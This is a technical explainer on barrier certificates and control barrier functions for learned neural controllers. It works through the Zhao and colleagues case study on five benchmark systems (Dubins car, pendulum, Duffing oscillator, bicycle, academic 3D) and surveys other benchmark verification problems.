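# Case studies of learned safe controllers on benchmark nonlinear systems

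## What a barrier certificate proves about a controller

A controller is a rule that determines what a machine's motors, brakes or steering do next, based on the machine's current condition. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote these rules as formulas. Many now train a neural network instead, which is a formula with a large number of adjustable constants that an optimisation program tunes on examples. Even if the trained network balances a pendulum or steers a car very well in test runs, those runs start from finitely many conditions and stop after a finite time, so they are weak evidence of safety for a machine that can hurt someone.

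A barrier certificate is a function of the machine's state, separate from the controller. If it has certain properties, it proves that the controlled machine will never enter a dangerous state from any permitted starting point. Prajna and Jadbabaie brought the idea to safety verification in the 2000s in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*. Later, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, trained the controller and the barrier together as a pair of neural networks. The evidence that this works comes mostly from case studies of pendulums, cars, oscillators, spacecraft and drones, usually in simulation.

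### The closed loop and the three sets

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at an instant, and its *dimension* is the length of that list. A pendulum has dimension two, for its angle and its angular speed. Write x for the state and u for the input, the quantity the controller may choose, such as the torque at the pivot. The physics then takes the form of a differential equation,

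x′ = f(x, u),

where x′ is the rate at which the state changes. A controller is a function of the state, u = k(x). Put it into the equation and the free input disappears:

x′ = f(x, k(x)).

Engineers call this combination of machine and controller the *closed loop*. If f and k are locally Lipschitz continuous, exactly one trajectory starts from each state.

Zhao and colleagues fix a domain, which is the region of states under consideration, and inside it a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states. The closed loop is safe if no trajectory from a starting state reaches an unsafe one while it remains in the domain. The guarantee does not cover a trajectory after it leaves the domain. In their case studies, however, the unsafe set fills the whole outer part of the domain, so a trajectory would have to pass through unsafe states before leaving.

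A system can be outside the unsafe set and still be unable to avoid entering it. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) gives the familiar example of a fast car a few metres from a wall, which has not hit the wall yet but is too late to avoid it by braking or steering. The boundary the car must not cross therefore lies short of the wall, and its location depends on speed and brakes as well as distance. A barrier certificate defines one such boundary and proves that the closed loop stays on the safe side of it.

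### Three conditions, and why a trajectory cannot cross

The certificate assigns a number B(x) to each state. In the strict form that Zhao and colleagues use, B must be differentiable, with continuous slopes, and meet three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
3. At every state in the domain where B(x) = 0, the Lie derivative of B is negative.

The *Lie derivative* is the rate at which B changes as the state moves along the closed loop. By the chain rule it is the slope of B in each coordinate times the speed of that coordinate, added up:

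L_f B(x) = (∂B/∂x₁)·f₁(x) + … + (∂B/∂xₙ)·fₙ(x),

with f here standing for the closed loop. Nobody has to solve the differential equation to compute this, because f already gives the velocity at each state.

Now suppose that some trajectory ran from a starting state to an unsafe one. B would be at most zero at the start and positive at the end. Since B changes continuously, there would be a last moment before the end at which it equalled zero. B would be positive just after that, so it could not be falling at that moment, but condition 3 makes it fall there. The trajectory therefore cannot exist, and the states with B ≤ 0 form an *invariant set*, meaning that a trajectory that begins among them stays among them for as long as it is in the domain.

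A barrier certificate argument sets no time limit, so *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) describes the result as a safety certificate for unbounded time. An alternative is to compute the set of states that the system can reach. Zhao and colleagues point out that this usually determines safety only up to a finite time horizon, and that the approximation errors may grow very large during the computation.

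Prajna and Jadbabaie stated their theorem with a weaker third condition, which only requires the Lie derivative to be zero or negative where B = 0. A function can satisfy this condition without proving safety, as an example in *Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan, 2019) shows. Take the system x′ = −1 and, with the sign changed to match the conditions above, B = −x³. B is zero only at x = 0, where its slope is also zero, so the Lie derivative is zero and the weaker condition holds. But the trajectory still moves from positive x to negative x, and B goes from negative to positive. The strict inequality rules out this candidate. Other writers keep the weaker inequality and instead require that the slope of B not vanish where B = 0.

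A valid certificate proves safety, but failure to find one proves very little. Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, notes that some safe systems have no barrier certificate. He also proves that every *robustly* safe system, meaning one that would stay safe under a small disturbance to its motion, has a certificate if the states outside the unsafe set are bounded and the starting and unsafe sets do not touch. This result is reassuring for engineering, where a system that is safe only without disturbances is not much use, but it does not help with finding the certificate.

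### An example by hand

A simple example is the system x′ = x + u, which has a single state variable x. With no input, the state moves away from zero exponentially. The starting states are those with |x| ≤ ½, the unsafe states are those with |x| ≥ 2, and the domain is |x| ≤ 3. The controller u = −2x gives the closed loop x′ = x − 2x = −x. A candidate barrier is B = x² − 1.

On the starting states B is at most ¼ − 1 = −¾, so condition 1 holds. On the unsafe states B is at least 4 − 1 = 3, so condition 2 holds. The slope of B is 2x and the speed is −x, so the Lie derivative is −2x². B is zero at x = 1 and x = −1, where the Lie derivative is −2, so condition 3 also holds and the closed loop is safe.

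With the controller off, the Lie derivative becomes +2x², which is +2 at both points, so the proof fails. It should fail, because a trajectory from x = ½ reaches x = 2 after about 1.4 units of time. The weak controller u = −1.1x passes, although it brings the state back towards zero ten times more slowly than u = −2x, because the certificate covers only safety, not how well the controller otherwise performs.

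This example required checking condition 3 at two points. In two dimensions the states with B = 0 generally form a curve, and in three dimensions a surface, so there are infinitely many points to check. Most of the work in the case studies goes into checking condition 3 at all of these points.

### Control barrier functions and the safety filter

A barrier certificate applies to a closed loop with one fixed controller, whereas a *control barrier function* (CBF) applies to the machine before anyone has chosen a controller. A CBF shows that at each state some allowed input will keep the machine safe. Abate (2025) draws the same distinction in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*.

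The standard definition, in Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, covers systems in which the input enters linearly, x′ = f(x) + g(x)u. A function h marks out the set of states where h(x) ≥ 0, and h is a CBF if

max over allowed u of [ L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u ] ≥ −α(h(x)).

The bracket is the rate of change of h under input u, so the left side is the highest rate that any allowed input can achieve (strictly a supremum, since a maximum need not exist). On the right, α is any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, and a common choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant. The inequality allows h to shrink quickly deep inside the set, where h is large, but more slowly near the edge and not at all on it. With α(h) = γh, an input that always satisfies the inequality keeps h from shrinking faster than an exponential decay, which never reaches zero. Outside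 the set the right side is positive, so h has to grow. Ames and colleagues count this as a practical benefit, because noise and modelling errors will sometimes push a real machine out of its safe set. Their theorem also requires that the slope of h not vanish on the edge, for the reason shown by the x³ example.

B is at most zero on the safe side and h is at least zero there, so B = −h converts one into the other, but some papers use different signs. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, write h ≤ 0 for the safe set and note that other references do the reverse. Ratschan's certificate is nonnegative on the starting states, and Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, use B for a function that is nonnegative on the safe side.

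Once a CBF is available, an engineer can put it between any controller and the machine as a *safety filter*. The controller proposes an input k(x), and at each instant the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖² subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x)).

If the proposed input satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the nearest input that does. The constraint is linear in u and the objective is quadratic, so finding this input is a quadratic program, which computers can solve very fast. Derajić notes that the same filter can be applied to inputs from a classical planner, a learned policy or a human operator.

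For the one-dimensional system with h = 1 − x² and α(h) = h, the inequality becomes u ≤ (1 − 3x²)/(2x) when x is positive. Suppose the controller outputs u = 0 everywhere. At x = 0.5 the limit is 0.25, so the filter leaves u unchanged. At x = 0.9 the limit is about −0.79, so the filter applies that value instead. At x = 1 it applies −1, which cancels the drift and holds the state still.

### Two senses of feasibility

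Ames and colleagues write the quadratic program for inputs of unlimited size, but real actuators have limits. Suppose the input in the example cannot exceed ½ in either direction. At x = 0.9 the filter needs an input of −0.79 or less, which is not available. A better filter would not help, because even at full effort the state grows at a rate of 0.4 and diverges. With this input limit, 1 − x² is not a CBF, but h = ¼ − x² works for the smaller set |x| ≤ ½.

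A state has *input feasibility* if some input within the actuator's limits satisfies the barrier condition there. Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting*, make it a separate item in their definition of a certificate. Zhao and colleagues use the word in its unrelated everyday sense when they conclude that their experiments confirm the "feasibility and efficacy" of their approach. They mean that the method works, in that training produced controllers and barriers that passed the check. A method can be feasible in that sense even if its filter sometimes has no admissible input to apply. The two senses are closer for a fixed controller, because if the controller's output always respects the limits, a valid certificate for the closed loop already accounts for them.

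### Why engineers learn barriers

The barriers in the examples above were lucky guesses. Before neural networks, the main systematic way to find one was *sum-of-squares programming*, which Prajna and Jadbabaie used in their original work. The engineer picks a template, such as all polynomials in the state up to degree four, and leaves the coefficients unknown. Each barrier condition requires some expression to be nonnegative on some set. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials is never negative, so a computer can use a standard form of convex optimisation to search for coefficients that allow such a decomposition, which then proves that the conditions hold.

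Critics usually object that the method needs polynomial models and scales badly. Dawson and colleagues raise both objections, and Vertovec and colleagues add that success typically depends on a careful choice of template. For a fixed degree, the computation grows only polynomially with the dimension, as Prajna and Jadbabaie stressed. A degree-four template, for example, has 15 coefficients with two state variables and 1,001 with ten. The computation grows steeply with the degree, however.

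Sum-of-squares programming needs polynomial equations, but some other systems can be rewritten in that form. A pendulum's equation contains the sine of its angle, which is not a polynomial, but adding the variables s = sin θ and c = cos θ, linked by s² + c² = 1, makes the equations polynomial. Prajna and Jadbabaie already mentioned this kind of recasting. Chaubey and colleagues apply it, without approximation, to a turning vehicle and to a multirotor drone moving in a vertical plane, and their filter kept every trajectory they tested safe. They also cite an earlier finding that Fossil 2.0, a tool that searches for a neural certificate and a controller together, failed to finish within 10,000 seconds on either system. Sum-of-squares programming is therefore still useful, and on some small robots it is ahead of neural certificate search.

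The other older method is *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*. It computes a value for each state, whose sign shows whether any allowed manoeuvre from that state can still avoid the danger. In principle, this yields the largest possible safe set and accounts for the actuator's limits. However, the standard solver stores the values on a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 101 points along each axis, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) counts 10,201 grid points for two state variables, more than 10⁸ for four, and more than 10¹² for six, which would take several terabytes to store. A coarser grid saves memory but makes interpolation between the stored values less accurate. In *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026), a coarse computation for a six-dimensional model car took over 115 hours,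 and the controller that relied on it crashed before finishing three laps because the interpolation was too imprecise.

A neural network needs neither a polynomial model nor a grid over the whole domain at run time. Zhao and colleagues train theirs on points sampled from the three sets, without simulating trajectories or guessing the barrier's form in advance. A larger network can also represent a more intricate barrier, which may enclose a larger safe set. However, training does not itself provide a proof. A network that meets all three conditions at every sampled point may still violate one of them between those points, so it is only a *candidate* until someone shows that the conditions hold at every state they cover. An SMT solver can do this by searching for a violating state or proving that none exists. Linear bound propagation can do it by bounding the network's output over whole regions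 at once. Vertovec and colleagues regard this check as the main computational bottleneck, which limits both the size of the network and the number of state variables.

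## A worked case: one controller and one barrier trained together on five systems

Hengjun Zhao, Xia Zeng, Taolue Chen, Zhiming Liu and Jim Woodcock carried out the whole procedure, from untrained networks to a finished proof, on five small systems. They released a preprint in 2020 and a journal version in 2021, together with a prototype program called nncontroller. In this early result, the networks are tiny, everything ran on one laptop, and no system has more than three state variables. A reader can therefore check most of the work by hand, which makes it a good case to go through in detail.

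### Two networks and one loss

Both networks take the state as input and have a single hidden layer, with five neurons in the controller and ten in the barrier. For a system with two state variables, this gives 21 adjustable constants in the controller and 41 in the barrier. The controller's neurons apply the common function ReLU, max(0, z), which has a kink at zero. A barrier needs continuous slopes, so its neurons apply a smoothed version that Zhao and colleagues call Bent-ReLU:

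a(z) = 0.5z + √(0.25z² + 0.0001).

This equals 0.01 at z = 0 and is almost indistinguishable from ReLU further out.

The training data are states on a regular grid over the domain, the starting set and the unsafe set. For the car, the grid over the domain has 256 × 256 = 65,536 points.

Training then reduces a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the two networks violate the three barrier conditions at the sampled states. Each condition has its own term:

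- at a starting state, max(0, B(x) + ε₁);
- at an unsafe state, max(0, −B(x) + ε₂);
- at a state in the domain where |B(x)| ≤ ε₄, max(0, L_f B(x) + ε₃).

The loss is a weighted sum of these terms over all the samples. With ε₁ = 0, a starting state where B = −0.3 adds nothing, and one where B = 0.2 adds 0.2. The tolerances ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ add a margin to the conditions, in the hope that they then also hold between the grid points. Condition 3 applies only where B is exactly zero, and a grid point will almost never lie on that curve, so the program uses ε₄ to test a thin band around it.

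The first two terms depend only on the barrier. The third depends on both networks, since the Lie derivative multiplies the slope of B by the closed loop's velocity, which the controller determines. Where trajectories would cross the barrier outwards, an optimisation step can change the controller to turn the velocity inwards, or move the barrier to a place where the velocity already points inwards. This is the argument for training them together, because an engineer who fixes one first may choose a barrier that no controller can enforce or a controller that has no barrier.

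The optimiser, a variant of stochastic gradient descent, splits the samples into 4,096 batches and adjusts the constants slightly after each one. It stops when a full pass through the data gives zero loss on every batch. If that has not happened after 100 passes, or 200 for the systems with three variables, the program restarts from new random constants, up to five times.

### Why zero loss did not suffice

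At zero loss, the networks are still only a candidate pair. To check them, nncontroller writes a query for iSAT3, an SMT solver that handles nonlinear formulas, to search for a state that violates any of the three conditions.

iSAT3 reasons about intervals. It takes a box of states, computes a range that must contain every value of the formula on that box, and splits the box if the range is too wide to settle the matter. Zhao and colleagues usually let it split down to a width of 0.001. They also replaced Bent-ReLU and its derivative with straight-line pieces plus bounds on the error, which speeds up the search. A proof that allows for those errors also covers the original network, but a perfectly good barrier can now fail the check because the error bounds are too loose.

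The first barrier for the car failed, even though the loss had reached zero in training with ε₁ = ε₂ = ε₃ = 0 and ε₄ = 0.01. Zhao and colleagues then raised ε₃ to 0.01 and continued training, and the new controller and barrier passed.

A pair with zero loss can still fail verification for three reasons. First, with ε₃ = 0, the third loss term vanishes when the Lie derivative is exactly zero, but the certificate requires a negative derivative, so the condition may not hold even at the grid points. Second, the grid is coarse compared with the band, with points about 0.047 apart in the distance direction. If B rises with a slope of 1 in that direction, the band |B| ≤ 0.01 is only 0.02 wide, so parts of the barrier can lie between grid points and go untested. Third, the first barrier may have been valid but too close to violation for iSAT3 to prove it. Zhao and colleagues recommend larger tolerances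 mainly for this last reason, to compensate for errors from the straight-line pieces and the interval arithmetic.

Larger tolerances make training slower, so the tolerances start at zero and increase only if the check fails. The controller and barrier for the Duffing oscillator passed with ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ all at zero. The pendulum needed ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₃ = 0.02.

Sometimes even a large ε₃ does not help. The Lie derivative is the length of the slope vector, times the length of the velocity vector, times the cosine of the angle between them. With a slope of length 1, a velocity of length 100 and an angle of 91 degrees, the Lie derivative is about −1.7. That seems safely negative, but a two-degree error in the slope's direction can change it to +1.7. For the two systems with three variables, Zhao and colleagues therefore added a term that divides the Lie derivative by both lengths and so penalises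 the angle directly. The bicycle's final setting of 0.35 requires an angle of at least 110 degrees at every sampled point in the band.

They call the method "verification-in-the-loop", which slightly overstates the verifier's role. When iSAT3 rejects a pair, training continues with larger tolerances, but the violating states are not added to the training data. The journal version lists counterexample-guided training as future work. Some of the same authors later gave up simultaneous training. *An Iterative Scheme of Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Systems*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, alternates between training a controller and certifying it.

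### The five systems

The running example is a *Dubins car*, which moves at a constant speed of 1 and can only steer. It should follow a straight line, and its state consists of its distance d from the line and its heading error θ:

d′ = sin θ, θ′ = −u.

The *inverted pendulum* has a torque u at its pivot that should keep it upright. Here θ is the angle from upright and ω the angular speed, for a mass of 1 kg and a length of 1 m:

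θ′ = ω, ω′ = 9.8(θ − θ³/6) + u.

A *Duffing oscillator* behaves like a damped weight on a spring that stiffens as it stretches, with position x and speed y:

x′ = y, y′ = −0.6y − x − x³ + u.

The pendulum and the oscillator come from *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019). Its method trains a neural controller, fits a much simpler program to the controller's behaviour, and proves a polynomial barrier for that program. The simple program then takes over whenever the network's action would move the system out of the certified region. For the pendulum, the simple program was the linear function −12.05 times the angle minus 5.87 times the angular speed.

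The *bicycle* moves at 10 m/s, and the controller must keep it from falling over by turning the handlebars. The state consists of the tilt x₁, the rate of tilting x₂ and the handlebar angle x₃, and the input is the rate at which the handlebars turn. With the constants filled in, the equations are

x₁′ = x₂,
x₂′ = 30 sin x₁ + 300 cos x₁ tan x₃ + 15u cos x₁ / cos² x₃,
x₃′ = u.

Zhao and colleagues did not train on these equations directly. They substituted u = ũ cos² x₃ − 20 cos x₃ sin x₃ and let the network choose ũ. The tangent term then cancels, leaving

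x₂′ = 30 sin x₁ + 15ũ cos x₁,
x₃′ = ũ cos² x₃ − 20 cos x₃ sin x₃.

The substitution simplifies the system considerably. The tilt no longer depends on the handlebar angle and obeys the equation of an inverted pendulum, while the handlebars return to the centre by themselves when ũ is small. The substitution is exact, so the proof also holds for the original bicycle. But finding it required knowledge of control theory, and Zhao and colleagues advertise their approach as needing considerably less of that expertise.

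The last system, *academic 3D*, has no physical meaning:

x₁′ = x₃ + 8x₂, x₂′ = −x₂ + x₃, x₃′ = −x₃ − x₁² + u.

In all five cases the starting set is a box around the origin, and every state in the domain outside a larger permitted box is unsafe. The last column below gives the area or volume of the starting set divided by that of the permitted box.

| System | Starting states | Permitted box | Domain | Starting share |
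|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car | d ±1, θ ±π/16 | d ±5, θ ±π/2 | d ±6, θ ±7π/10 | 2.5% |
| Inverted pendulum | both ±π/9 | both ±π/6 | both ±π/2 | 44% |
| Duffing oscillator | x ±2.5, y ±2 | both ±5 | both ±6 | 20% |
| Bicycle | all ±π/30 | all ±π/3 | all ±π/2.5 | 0.1% |
| Academic 3D | all ±0.2 | all ±2 | all ±2.2 | 0.1% |

The journal version uses the same five systems as the preprint but different sets for the bicycle. In the preprint, Zhao and colleagues gave the bicycle the same boxes as academic 3D, ±0.2, ±2 and ±2.2. The two larger boxes include a handlebar angle of π/2 ≈ 1.57, where the tangent in the original equations is undefined. The running times are the same in both versions, which suggests that Zhao and colleagues corrected the description without repeating the experiment.

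### An earlier study with a fixed barrier

The bicycle and academic 3D systems come from *Learning Deep Neural Network Controllers for Dynamical Systems with Safety Guarantees* (Deshmukh, Kapinski and colleagues, 2020; first presented in 2019), which also includes the Dubins car with the same starting and unsafe sets. Its main difference from the worked case is that the user supplies the barrier and only the controller is trained. For academic 3D, Deshmukh and colleagues approximated the system by a linear one near the origin, took a function that proves the linear system is stable, and verified that one of that function's level sets works as a control barrier function for the full system.

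Their training loop does use counterexamples. An optimiser searches for controller constants that keep a penalty low, and the SMT solver dReal then looks for a state on the barrier where the Lie derivative is not safely negative. If dReal finds one, the loop adds it to the states on which the optimiser evaluates the penalty, and the search resumes. The car took two to four rounds, the bicycle 35, and academic 3D 37 or 47 depending on the network. Total running time was about 10 to 22 seconds for the car, under 15 minutes for the bicycle and 24 to 29 minutes for academic 3D. The method failed on a fourth problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart, which has four state variables, and Deshmukh and colleagues attribute the failure to the solver.

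A barrier supplied by hand can be wrong in ways the loop doesn't detect, because the loop checks only condition 3 and assumes the barrier meets the other two. The quadratic barrier that Deshmukh and colleagues print for the bicycle is about −0.13 at a tilt of 1.1 radians with the other two variables at zero. B should be positive there, because the tilt exceeds the limit of π/3 ≈ 1.05. Unless the printed matrix contains a misprint, the certified region extends slightly into the unsafe set. The query that Zhao and colleagues send to iSAT3 covers all three conditions and would have caught this.

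### Training and checking times

Zhao and colleagues ran the training five times on each system, because the random starting constants and the shuffled batches make the time unpredictable.

| System | Average learning time (s) | Fastest and slowest run (s) | Runs with a restart | Checking time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car | 26 | 15–65 | 0 of 5 | 8 |
| Inverted pendulum | 219 | 44–478 | 1 of 5 | 15 |
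| Duffing oscillator | 219 | 48–851 | 1 of 5 | 5 |
| Bicycle | 766 | 123–1,528 | 3 of 5 | 1,345 |
| Academic 3D | 891 | 241–2,522 | 2 of 5 | 6,071 |

All 25 runs eventually reached zero loss, though seven needed at least one restart. Run times varied a lot around the averages. For the Duffing oscillator, one run took 851 seconds and the other four averaged 61, giving an overall average of 219 seconds.

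Checking takes seconds for two state variables, but 22 minutes for the bicycle and an hour and 41 minutes for academic 3D. This is roughly the increase expected from a solver that splits boxes. A square with sides of 4.4 contains 19 million cells of width 0.001, and a cube with the same sides contains 85 billion. The solver can rule out most of the space in much larger boxes, but it needs small ones near the barrier. Two systems are too few to establish how checking time grows, and academic 3D took over four times as long as the bicycle despite its simpler equations.

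The checking times also cover only one fine-tuned pair per system and exclude any failed checks before it. The study therefore measures how reliably training reaches zero loss, but not how often a trained pair is valid. The rate of valid pairs would have been more useful, because the method's main advantage is the proof.

Solvers have become faster since. Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025), in *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, certified barriers for a pendulum and a bicycle in about 10 and 18 seconds on a laptop. These times are only loosely comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues, because the 2025 paper uses discrete time steps and first replaces the system's equations with a neural network fitted to 2,000 samples. The certificate therefore covers that network, not the original equations. The difference could be serious for the bicycle,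 because the network was fitted on a box of ±2.2 in each variable, which again contains the angles where the tangent is undefined.

### How hard the cases were

The starting shares in the table vary by a factor of more than 400. On the pendulum, the barrier has to fit between a box of ±20 degrees and a box of ±30 degrees. Zhu and colleagues had used the same starting box in their introductory example but let the pendulum swing to 90 degrees, which gives a share of only 5%. Zhao and colleagues therefore made the problem much harder. On the bicycle and academic 3D, the starting box has a tenth of the permitted width in each direction, so the barrier has plenty of room. Part of the gap between 44% and 0.1% arises because volumes shrink quickly with dimension, but the three-variable problems are also looser when compared by width. A valid barrier certifies every state with B ≤ 0, which is a larger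 set than the starting box. The plots show these sets, but Zhao and colleagues do not give their volumes.

The Duffing oscillator does not need a controller to be safe, because the spring and damping keep it inside the permitted box when u = 0. From the worst starting corner, x = 2.5 with y = −2 (or its mirror image), the speed peaks at about 4.6, below the limit of 5. A controller that does nothing would therefore have solved the problem, although proving it would still have required a barrier. This may also help explain why the oscillator passed the check with zero tolerances. The other four systems do need control. Without it, the pendulum and the bicycle fall over, a car with any heading error drifts away from its line, and in academic 3D the trajectory from x₁ = −0.2, x₂ = x₃ = 0 diverges towards minus infinity.

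The proof also uses an approximate pendulum equation, with θ − θ³/6 in place of sin θ. Zhu and colleagues had replaced non-polynomial terms with Taylor expansions, and Zhao and colleagues kept the resulting equation, although iSAT3 could have handled the sine, as it did for the car. Within 30 degrees the two expressions differ by at most 0.0003, so the error in the angular acceleration is about 0.003 rad/s², compared with 4.9 rad/s² from gravity at 30 degrees. But the cubic underestimates gravity, which is the unsafe direction, and the proof doesn't explicitly allow for the error. The barrier very probably works for the true sine as well, but showing this would take a second check.

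### Unlimited inputs and poor driving

The basic method does not limit the input, because the controller's output layer passes its value on unchanged and no term in the loss penalises large values. This matters for the pendulum because, if it starts at 20 degrees and moves outwards at 20 degrees per second, no controller can stop it before 30 degrees using a motor with a maximum torque below about 4.5 N·m. The certificate would not apply to a pendulum with such a motor unless the network's output stayed within the motor's range. To limit the input, Zhao and colleagues propose an output layer that clips it to a chosen range [−c, c], which they demonstrate on the car with c = 3.

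The verified car was safe but followed its line poorly. Zhao and colleagues simulated it for 60 units of time from a starting distance of −1 and a heading error of −0.19. The distance error was large throughout, although it stayed well within the limit of 5. Under the car's equations, if the controller outputs zero steering while the car is parallel to the line but some distance from it, the car will continue alongside the line forever, which the barrier does not rule out.

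Raising ε₂ to 0.8 pushed the barrier further from the unsafe set and reduced the error, but the car still settled more than 0.5 away from its line. Zhao and colleagues then added two terms to the loss. One requires the closed loop's velocity to be almost zero at the target state, and the other requires it to be clearly nonzero everywhere outside a small circle around the target. Together they rule out resting points outside the circle, at least at the sampled states, and in simulation the car now converged to the line. A smaller circle made it converge faster but overshoot more. The added terms don't prove convergence, since a trajectory could still circle the target indefinitely. The final controllers for the bicycle and academic 3D systems were trained with these stability terms. Those listed for the pendulum and the oscillator were not, so the pendulum's certificate guarantees only that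 it stays within 30 degrees of upright, not that it comes to rest upright.

Zhao and colleagues compared their neural controller's performance with that of the *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR), a textbook method that approximates the system by a linear one and computes the linear controller with the lowest weighted sum of squared errors and squared inputs. After some tuning of the stability terms, their controller performed about as well as LQR on the car. They call this a preliminary experiment, and their plot compares the two controllers from a single starting state. They leave finding neural controllers that are better than linear ones to future work.

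With the weights they chose, the LQR controller for the car works out to

u = d + 1.73θ,

which has two constants, against the network's 21. It is also possible to prove this controller safe by hand. Consider V = d²/2 + 1 − cos θ. Along the closed loop its rate of change is

d sin θ + sin θ·(−d − 1.73θ) = −1.73θ sin θ,

which is never positive in the domain, so V cannot increase. V is at most 0.52 on the starting states and at least 1 on the unsafe ones, and no trajectory can get from one to the other. For this car, then, a classical controller with a three-line proof does everything that the trained pair does.

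The training still had value. The proof by hand depends on guessing V, and the guess works because the terms with d happen to cancel. There is no general recipe for such guesses, whereas nncontroller applied the same procedure to all five systems without a barrier to start from. The procedure does need tuning, however. The full loss has six weights and eight tolerances, and according to nncontroller, success depends heavily on four of the tolerances. The settings that passed the check are different for every system.

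## Which systems serve as benchmarks, and what each one tests

The five systems of Zhao and colleagues belong to a larger set of benchmarks shared by papers on learned barriers. Some come from older work on certifying systems without control inputs, some from control textbooks, and others from models of vehicles and networks. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) tests a training method on 13 systems of the first kind. A yearly competition supplies problems with a neural controller already in place, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives its latest results. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) compares the simulators in which controllers learn by trial and error.

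| System | Dimension | Control input | Where it appears | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | no | Kranzlmüller and colleagues, Vertovec and colleagues | barrier must follow one branch of a curve |
| Exponential | 2 | no | the same two | exponential and sine terms |
| Polynomial | 2 | no | the same two | cubic term, awkward obstacles |
| hi-ord | 4, 6, 8 | no | Kranzlmüller and colleagues | number of variables |
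| Inverted pendulum | 2 | yes | Zhao and colleagues, Sasaki and colleagues | falls over without control |
| Double integrator | 2 | yes | textbooks | braking distance |
| Cart-pole | 4 | yes | Vertovec and colleagues, Sasaki and colleagues | one force for cart and pole |
| Unicycle or Dubins car | 3 or 4 | yes | Zhao and colleagues, Sasaki and colleagues | steering moves the car only indirectly |
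| Spacecraft docking | 4 or 6 | yes | Sasaki and colleagues | speed limit depends on distance |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | yes | Kushwaha and Biron | must tilt before it can move sideways |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | yes | Sasaki and colleagues | many variables, coupled rotations |
| Traffic, oscillator and population networks | as many as wanted | varies | network theory | size |

### Verification problems with no input

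The most common of these is Darboux:

x₁′ = x₂ + 2x₁x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ + 2x₁² − x₂².

The domain is the square from −2 to 2 in both variables. Trajectories start with x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2. The unsafe states, where x₁ + x₂² ≤ 0, fill the inside of a parabola. According to Vertovec and colleagues, earlier work reported that convex optimisation finds no polynomial barrier of degree below six for this system, which made it a popular test of how flexible neural barriers are.

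Let p = 12x₂² − 8x₁² + 10x₁ − 5. Along any trajectory, p′ = −2x₂p, which makes p a Darboux polynomial. If p is zero it stays zero, so no trajectory can cross the curve p = 0. This curve is a hyperbola, with all the starting states above its upper branch and all the unsafe states between its two branches, so the system is safe. But B = −p fails the strict form of condition 3, because its Lie derivative is zero on the curve. Moving the barrier slightly into the region between the branches doesn't fix this, because the new curve is still a hyperbola with two branches, and the derivative is negative along the upper one, as required, but positive along the lower one. A barrier that follows only the upper branch does pass, and a small network can take that shape.

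Kranzlmüller and colleagues certified Darboux in all ten of their runs, using a network with eight hidden neurons. Fossil succeeded in nine. Two other tools, SynNBC and PRoTECT, failed because they describe unsafe regions with boxes, and a box cannot enclose a parabola tightly.

The high-order systems, often called hi-ord, test size instead. In the eight-dimensional version each variable is the rate of change of the one before it:

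x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = x₃, …, x₇′ = x₈,
x₈′ = −576x₁ − 2400x₂ − 4180x₃ − 3980x₄ − 2273x₅ − 800x₆ − 170x₇ − 20x₈.

All eight variables start between 0.9 and 1.1, and a state is unsafe if all eight lie between −2.2 and −1.8. This is an easier problem than its dimension suggests, since the system is linear and has a barrier that one can write down by hand. Take

v = 576x₁ + 1824x₂ + 2356x₃ + 1624x₄ + 649x₅ + 151x₆ + 19x₇ + x₈.

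Substituting the equations gives v′ = −v. The coefficients are all positive and add up to 7,200, so B = −v/7200 − 1 is at most −1.9 on the starting states and at least 0.8 on the unsafe ones. Where B = 0, its Lie derivative is −1. The barrier is a plane. For this system, Kranzlmüller and colleagues used a network with a single linear layer, which can represent only planes.

The domain extends to ±2.2 in each variable, but x₈ initially falls at a rate of about 14,400, so every trajectory leaves the domain within 0.0003 units of time. A certificate that holds only inside the domain therefore covers almost none of the motion, although the plane above happens to work everywhere.

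The smaller versions keep only the first four or six coefficients of the eight-dimensional system, which changes their dynamics. The fastest part of the four-dimensional version decays at a rate of nearly 4,000, compared with 4 in the eight-dimensional one, so a tool's running times on the three versions depend on more than the number of variables.

The exponential system replaces polynomials with other functions:

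x₁′ = e^(−x₁) + x₂ − 1, x₂′ = −sin² x₁.

In Kranzlmüller and colleagues' version, both variables start between −0.9 and −0.1, and a state is unsafe when both are between 0.4 and 1. Their linear network failed in every run, and they concluded that it was not expressive enough. However, the barrier B = x₂ + 0.1x₁ + 0.09 is linear and meets all three conditions, with a Lie derivative below −0.005 wherever B = 0 in the domain. That margin is thin, so it is more likely that training did not find such a barrier, or that the method's bounds on the derivative were too loose to confirm one.

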